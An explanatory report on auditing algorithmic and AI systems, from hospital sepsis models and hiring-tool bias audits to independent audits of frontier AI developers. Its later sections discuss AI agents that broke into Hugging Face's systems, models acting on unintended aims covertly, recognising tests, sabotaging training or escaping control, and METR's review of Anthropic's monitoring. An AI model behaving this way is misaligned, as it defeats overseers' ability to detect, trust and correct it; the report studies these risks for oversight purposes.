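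The disagreement was partly over how to define sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not meaningful to patients. Results also varied between hospitals, so one hospital could not rely on another's result, good or bad. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

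Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The study found no sign that the second version worked disproportionately badly for any age group, sex, race or ethnicity.

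False alarms remained common. With the cut-off set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's could miss many more cases or give its staff too many alerts to handle. At Michigan, the researchers also had to exclude 30 per cent of sepsis cases, because those patients became ill in their first hour, before a blood count had made the score reliable.

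Even these figures may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived. They did not test whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, despite its bad published result and the release of a better version.

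### Auditing from the outside

The researchers in both medical studies had hospital records. Auditors without such records have to gather evidence from the outside.

Auditors can check a system in use by opening test accounts. An auditor might create two accounts on a job website that differ only in the user's stated sex, use them in the same way at the same time, and compare the adverts. Adverts also vary by chance, so the auditor needs pairs of identical accounts for comparison. If identical accounts share 90 per cent of their adverts, while the man's and the woman's share 70 per cent, chance explains only part of the difference. *Applied and Filtered* cites research from 2015 that found women saw fewer adverts for highly paid jobs. Later work found that a platform's own software could produce such gaps regardless of whom the advertiser chose to target.

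Auditors can also write a program that sends thousands of queries and saves each answer with its time and place. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes an American audit of Google which found that searches for names associated with African Americans were significantly more likely to bring up adverts for arrest records. This method suits services that anyone can query, but it records only what the system shows, not what happens to people afterwards.

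Volunteers can donate records of what they saw, for example through a browser extension. These records come from real use, but donors may not resemble other users. Suppose a site shows a misleading job advert to 2 per cent of younger users and 10 per cent of older ones. If 80 per cent of donors are young, the donated data would show a rate of 3.6 per cent. If the site's users are half young and half old, the true rate is 6 per cent. An auditor can correct for age by giving older donors more weight, provided they resemble older users who did not donate. Donated records may also contain other people's messages, so the auditor should collect as little as possible.

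Complaints and incident reports can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. For example, the woman whom a program confused with a stranger could report the error. A useful report gives the date, what the person entered, what the system did and what happened next, so that someone can try to reproduce the fault.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a fault is. Thirty complaints from 10,000 users is a lower rate than 12 from 1,000, and a company with an easy complaints form may receive more complaints than a worse company whose form is hard to find. People also cannot complain about a decision made by software if they do not know that software made it.

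### Chatbots that remember their users

Auditing with test accounts works less well when a system adapts to each person. Suppose a woman has used a chatbot for months and often mentions her children. When she asks which jobs to apply for, it suggests part-time work below her qualifications. An auditor who asks the same question from a new account gets a list of ambitious jobs and finds no problem.

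*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that many audits wrongly assume that auditors can specify harm without observing real use, that members of a group experience it alike, and that it stays the same over time. For example, a user may at first welcome recommendations for food from her own culture and later see them as a stereotype. Cha cites an experiment in which a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to people with women's names.

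Auditors could give test accounts a conversation history, but they could cover only a few of the possible histories. It is more practical to ask volunteers for permission to repeat their questions with the chatbot's memory switched off. If switching it off consistently changes the answer over several runs, the history is probably responsible.

Cha argues that if a chatbot learned what each user finds harmful, people whose views differ from its defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves, so those already worst served would do the most work and lose the most privacy. She proposes letting users mark a harmful answer when they receive it and choose whether to adopt descriptions of harm that others have written.

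Cha offers an argument, not a new experiment, so it is still unknown how often one-off tests miss such harms. The argument is strongest for answers that people can reasonably read in different ways. Cha sets aside slurs and overt abuse, where people broadly agree about the harm and fixed tests remain useful.

### What users and communities find

Rezk and colleagues tested how well ordinary users can audit a search engine. In three workshops in late 2025, 21 people searched a copy of Wikipedia with two ranking programs, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to match meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the neural program scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality, based on one researcher's judgments of relevance. Participants looking at the same results asked why almost everyone was a dead European man. The program had scored well because it found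 famous doctors, and the score didn't account for which ones it left out.

Workshop participants were also slow to question a manipulated result. For a search on the painkiller Tylenol, the researchers had secretly added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the entry for a person called Helen Keaney, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five. Participants questioned the entry only after repeated prompting, because they had come to trust the neural program after its earlier results seemed sensible. Users may therefore miss deliberate manipulation that a technical auditor would know to look for, even if they are good at noticing who is missing from a list.

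Communities can also supply knowledge that outside experts lack. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i. They describe a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook that mentioned a welcome, rising tensions and his death, but left out that he had tried to kidnap a ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. Each sentence might pass a fact-check, but a teacher who knew the history would see what was missing. The educators wanted tools that trace where knowledge came from and who passed it on, as Hawaiian tradition does, rather than only link to a web page.

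Neither group represents users in general. Most people in the search workshops were under 35, and many were students. Zhao and colleagues caution that the harms and designs they found may not apply elsewhere. Members of the same community also disagree with each other, so a few confident speakers can give a false impression of consensus.

Small groups will also often miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one search in 1,000 and 21 people make 20 searches each, the chance that anyone sees it is 1 − 0.999^420, or about 34 per cent. Users' findings are best used to decide what to measure. If participants notice that a list of doctors is nearly all male, for example, an auditor can check thousands of other searches for the same pattern.

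### Systems built from several components

Suppose the CV tool has three components: a PDF reader that extracts the text, a language model that summarises it, and a program that scores the summary. The PDF reader sometimes drops the dates from a two-column CV. The language model then describes the missing years as a gap in employment, and the scoring program marks the applicant down. The language model and the scoring program would each pass a test on clean text, and the PDF reader might pass a test that counted only the words it recovered. To find the fault, someone has to follow a CV through the whole system.

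*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on audits of this kind, selected from 4,259. It distinguishes faults between components of one system, faults between a system and the people or setting around it, and faults between separate AI systems. The last kind could arise when a language model summarises patients' records for another program that predicts their risk.

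In their review, Davis and colleagues found little established practice. About two-thirds of the publications proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one, fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Only a quarter discussed the involvement of outside vendors, and developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them rarely worked together to trace faults from one to the other. They searched for publications in late 2024, so practice may have improved since.

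The aviation industry has audited the interfaces between components since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues point out that these audits did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter its errors. These audits help only if the company repeats them after each change.

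For the CV tool, the developer should give every application a reference number and save what each component passes to the next. If results worsen after the developer updates all three components, they can restore the old ones one at a time and rerun the same CVs. That takes three runs but may miss a fault that arises only when two new components work together. Testing every combination of old and new takes eight runs (2³) for three components and 1,024 for ten, so the developer would do better to update one component at a time.

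It may not have that choice if another company controls a component. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. If a supplier instead replaces a model without notice, the problem is harder to see, because the tool still produces scores but nobody has tested them. The developer's contract should require advance notice of changes and enough time with both versions to compare them.

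## Audits of companies that build the most capable models

The company that supplies the language model inside the CV tool knows far more about the model than the supermarket does, including which faults turned up in testing, who can copy it and what managers discussed before releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a business that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. The paper covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Laws more often define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

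### Why the audit covers the whole company

A developer's model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so an audit of its released products would have missed those agents. In the same month, Anthropic was using its most capable model, which it called "Model 2", only internally.

Security is another reason to audit the company as well as its product. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove safeguards that work well with ordinary customers, and testing the model's answers will not show how many employees can copy those weights.

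Auditors also need to examine how a company makes safety decisions, because the people who judge whether a model is safe work for the company that wants to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks, or to approve a model early so that it launches on time. Dated records can expose this pressure. If they show that managers raised a risk limit the day after a model exceeded it, the auditor should ask why.

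Safeguards can also lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, in this case those involving chemical and biological misuse. Because a test at release can only show that a classifier works at that time, someone has to keep checking that it stays on.

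In its June progress report, METR (2026) explained that it now prefers assessing a whole company at regular intervals to checking one model at release. It had already tried this approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Regular assessments cover internal models and are not tied to a launch date, but a company may release a new model the week after an assessment ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends adding a review after each major release or serious incident, and treating a finding as expired once its assumptions no longer hold.

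### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report that a company's safeguards work, even if one only read the company's summary and the other spent months checking its records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits.

| Level | What the auditor checks | Access and trust | What a reader can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
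|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The finding holds if the company's information is sound | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well as its systems | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | The finding depends less on the company's word | A realistic near-term goal |
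| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The auditor verifies more claims directly | Subtle errors are less likely to have escaped | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | The auditor takes almost nothing on trust | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Each level takes more time and money than the one below it, because the auditor has more claims to verify. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. It also calls for companies and researchers to run trials of the two highest levels now, so that the methods exist when they are needed for more dangerous models.

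The higher levels are very hard to achieve. Suppose a company claims to have told the auditor about every model it runs. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept the list and test a model on it. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview engineers and read the minutes of release meetings to look for models missing from the list. To rule out a deliberate lie, the auditor would also have to account for the company's computers. If the declared models account for only 900,000 of the million processor-hours used in a month, the company must explain the other 100,000. Even then, the auditor needs some way of knowing that the company has not hidden a second data centre.

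The levels measure how thorough an audit was, and a careless company can undergo a very thorough one. A customer who sees "AAL-2" on a company's website still needs to ask what the auditor concluded.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Cooley describes it as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about four months to do that many. The act requires audits only for developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million.

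These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also protect the weights of unreleased models and use outside evaluators. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of their assessments of internal use. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

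Each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls and governance, identifies any material departures from the law and recommends improvements where appropriate. The auditor must have suitable expertise, be free of certain conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

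Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the emergency management agency and the state attorney general. California requires less of its registered auditors, whose reports may go only to the client. Cooley warns companies that a report could guide regulators' investigations or be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Companies that heed this warning may dispute their auditors' criticisms.

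The act specifies which subjects a company's framework must cover, but the company sets its own risk thresholds. For example, one developer might promise not to release a model that fails more than 5 per cent of its safety tests, while another sets the limit at 20 per cent. If each built a model that failed 10 per cent, the first would have to withhold its model for an auditor to report that it had kept its promise, but the second could release an equally dangerous model and still be reported as compliant.

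Companies have already argued over how binding their safety frameworks should be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for supplementing its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Illinois has limited that flexibility by requiring frameworks to cover internal use, but companies still choose the thresholds.

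California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit. If a company in California publishes a framework and then ignores it, the state depends on whistleblowers, incidents or its own investigation to find out.

### The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors

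In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed two outside checks, one of whether a developer follows its framework and another of whether the framework is good enough. The July 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but different tests of company size.

| Rule | Companies covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
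| Illinois law | Annual revenue above $500 million | Yearly audit of compliance with the act |
| FRONTIER bill, large developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER bill, very large developers | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus an assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

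The spending test would cover a young company that has raised billions and trained a powerful model but sold very little, whereas Illinois would not require an audit of that company until its revenue grew.

Under the bill, only verification organisations with a federal licence could carry out the assessment of adequacy. Applicants would have to submit their methods to an official in the Commerce Department and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The official would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its methods had become obsolete or if it had verified models whose catastrophic risks were not acceptably low. In the second case, the organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

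This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which Gujarat's pollution auditors lacked while the plants hired and paid them. But it may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, leaving developers unsure which ones matter. The strength of the threat also depends on how well the government can discover that a verifier was wrong.

Under the bill's unusual definition of acceptable risk, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, this treats a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage as an expected loss of $10 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $11 billion would pass. The people who would suffer the damage may not be those who benefit.

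The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helped with weapons, carried out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A model that marked down women's CVs across the country would fall outside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audits also cover unreliable behaviour and social harms such as addiction to AI.

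A federal law could override the Illinois audit before it starts. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that adapted the FRONTIER Act, tightening some parts and loosening others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was clearly better than no federal law.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors without waiting for a law. The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that they would do so by 31 December and would also set up internal safety teams, according to Reuters. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

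The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors, so the work may turn out to be larger than either side expected when they agreed on a fee and scope. Even so, the accord could produce audits of these companies well before Illinois requires any.

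### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published an outside review of the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had published the 186-page report in August and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating.

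#### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic based its case on eight claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It expected little harm from the forms of misalignment it already knew about, and considered it very unlikely that a model had a severe, undiscovered fault that affected all its behaviour. It thought safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave, but was less sure of this if the fault was both undiscovered and pervasive. The remaining claims covered faults that appear only in certain situations, deliberate sabotage of a model's training, and whether Anthropic had considered the right dangers.

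The report also listed reasons the case might fail. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, their abilities might change suddenly as they grew, and some faults might appear only in untested circumstances. Anthropic also published Claude's review of the assessment, but this is hardly an independent opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

#### What METR saw and concluded

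In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call METR's review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any passage from it, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method, but the reviewers did not change any conclusion.

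Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

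Whether METR's agreement extends to later models depends on which part of the argument it rests on. The risk can be treated, very roughly, as the product of three chances: that a model has harmful aims, that it can act on them unnoticed, and that the safeguards then fail. With invented values of 5, 2 and 50 per cent, the risk is 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. If a more capable successor could act unnoticed half the time, the risk would be 1.25 per cent, or one in 80, even though its aims and the safeguards were no worse. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little reassurance about later ones.

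The review was closer to checking an argument than to auditing a company. METR could point out where the evidence did not support a claim, but could not search for evidence that Anthropic had omitted or failed to collect. Even modest extra access can matter a lot. The reviewers saw examples that are missing from the public version, and these lowered their opinion of one of Anthropic's main safeguards.

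METR had reached a similar verdict in its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February 2026 report. METR agreed that the risk from AI speeding up research was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. For anyone deciding whether to trust the company's next report, the criticism of the evidence is more useful than the fact that both reviews agreed with the conclusion.

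#### More access and more redaction

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. They also received company computers and workspace, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

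METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) re-examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with wider access to non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This finding is more useful than a general opinion about risk because a company can attach a duty to a threshold, such as stronger security or a pause. An auditor must also record which version of a threshold applied, because companies can change them, as Anthropic had done with its threshold for automated research since its previous report.

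Readers could check much less of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report, says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Without seeing that evidence, readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

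The reviewers in October had seen only Anthropic's report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment, which made its judgement better informed. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from that assessment, so the public had to take more of METR's judgement on trust.

### Whether the field is ready for compulsory audits

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether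 training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

This is a serious problem for Illinois, which tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards. Such standards exist for checking records and controls but, if Cotra is right, not for judging whether a company could lose control of a model, which is the question that worries people most. A compulsory audit might then make a researcher's uncertain judgement look like an official pass.

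Supporters of mandatory audits reply that auditors will not develop good methods until someone needs their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that the field must grow quickly without lowering its standards. It proposes accreditation for auditors, a non-profit body to oversee them under government-approved standards, and research and trials to make deeper audits possible. It also argues that voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they bear costs that careless rivals avoid. A legal duty to undergo audits would remove that disadvantage and give auditors a reason to hire and train people before the work arrives.

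Demand alone may not produce good auditors, though. Gujarat required pollution audits for more than a decade and had plenty of auditors, but many of their readings were false. A legal deadline also doesn't guarantee that standards will be ready on time. The European Union set a deadline for its rules on high-risk AI systems, then postponed it, partly because the standards were late. Illinois's audits start almost 18 months after its law was enacted, which is a short time to write standards for the most capable models, given that the EU has struggled to write them for simpler systems.

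The shortage of people is easier to solve because so few companies are involved. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had a resident team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 auditors in total. Finding 36 people with the right skills, no stake in the companies and no plans to work for them will be difficult, but it does not require a large new profession.

Immature audit methods are more useful for finding faults than for certifying that there are none. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies have a serious hidden fault, and that audits find three of those faults and raise no false alarms. Those three companies learn what to repair, but seven of the 97 that pass still have a fault, so a pass lowers the probability of a fault only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If better methods found nine of the ten faults, only about 1 per cent of the companies that passed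 would still have one.

Legislators can require audits now if they choose carefully what auditors must certify. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release, who can copy the weights and whether the company reported incidents on time. These checks require competent people and full access to the records, but no scientific breakthrough. The report should address whether a model has hidden aims in a separate section, where the auditor presents the evidence and explains how uncertain it is but does not issue a pass.

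That would answer much of Cotra's objection, though she also wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can debate it and use it to develop standards. Illinois lets companies redact the published report. If they remove as much as Anthropic did in November, other researchers may learn very little about how to do audits better, even if state officials learn a good deal from them.

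## What audits have achieved in practice

Two laws have required audits for long enough that outsiders can check the results. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first audit reports in late 2024.

### New York requires an audit but sets no pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

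The law does not require any particular audit result. If the supermarket opened shops in New York, it could publish an impact ratio of 0.6 for women and keep using its CV tool without breaking this law. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, including a city law that a different agency enforces. The drafters expected publicity to reduce bias, because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and employers would want better ones. But applicants who need work urgently are unlikely to turn down a job because of an impact ratio.

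Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two supermarkets could therefore use the same tool, but only one would need an audit because its recruiters give the score more weight than any other factor.

### Most employers published nothing

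For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker would, about five months after enforcement began. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. A few may still have been looking for an auditor, or have posted the report where the students did not find it. Others may have withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

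Employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish them. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a year-long violation costs at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio could help the person suing.

Published audits can understate how often tools have problems if employers with bad results are less likely to publish them. Suppose 100 employers each have a tool audited, and half of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only 5 of the 50 with bad results do, 11 per cent of the published audits will report a ratio below 0.8. Selective publication may help explain why 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8.

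### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, because the city keeps no central collection. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. This is consistent with the 96 per cent above because each audit contains many ratios. If 4 per cent of ratios are low and they are independent, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56 per cent chance of including at least one low ratio.

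The true ratios may be worse than the published ones, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share would be 28 per cent under the more plausible assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

Some audits barely examined the tool. Auditors may use test data when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. One audit used scores from a random-number function. Random scores do not depend on race or sex, so with enough invented applicants every ratio comes out close to 1, however biased the real tool is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret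 it.

Real records can also mislead, because auditors may pool them from several employers and kinds of job. The supermarket could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling would explain this, but the reports did not make clear whether the data had been pooled.

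Suppose a tool screens 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers for finance jobs. It selects 500 Black and 400 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 200 Black and 300 white applicants for the finance jobs. Overall, it selects 700 of 2,000 applicants from each group, so the pooled impact ratio is 1. For finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67.

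Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26 per cent of the applications from Black people, and 15 per cent of those from Asian people, went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by US standards. According to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the tool had treated these groups like the most favoured one. Bommasani and Bana did not look at New York's published audits, but their results suggest that the pooled figures in those audits can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

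### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that it had received few (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason when they called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer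 that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts audits under the law, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

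The Comptroller found 17 potential violations where the department had found 1, which is strong evidence that the department's review was superficial. Because the Comptroller described the violations only as potential, and one company could account for several, the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 names came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

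The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations fully. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

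The point about resources is fair, since Mayuga had testified that her department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and that the city had given it no new money for the law. The point about evidence is much weaker, because a department that waits for complaints, and does not receive most of them, would be unlikely to have any evidence.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early concerns. More staff would remove the department's main reason for waiting for complaints, but employers would still not have to meet any particular ratio. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders only a study of how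 such tools affect the city's own employees.

Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but left out its audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that from October 2027, employers there must tell applicants what a tool does and what data it uses. They do not have to test the tool for bias, although courts may consider such testing in a discrimination case.

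### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty (Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report*, 2025). These duties range from simple ones, such as having a contact point for users, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to fundamental rights or public debate.

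Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, conducted 17 of the first 19 audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments* notes that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

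| Opinion on each duty | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Even so, 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion. One failed duty is usually enough to result in one. If a platform has 30 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each, it has an 84 per cent chance of failing at least one.

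The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because these percentages leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. Suppose an auditor judges 100 duties and fails the platform on 10. The next year the platform's compliance is the same, but the auditor withholds an opinion on five of those 10. The share of negative opinions falls from 10 to about 5 per cent.

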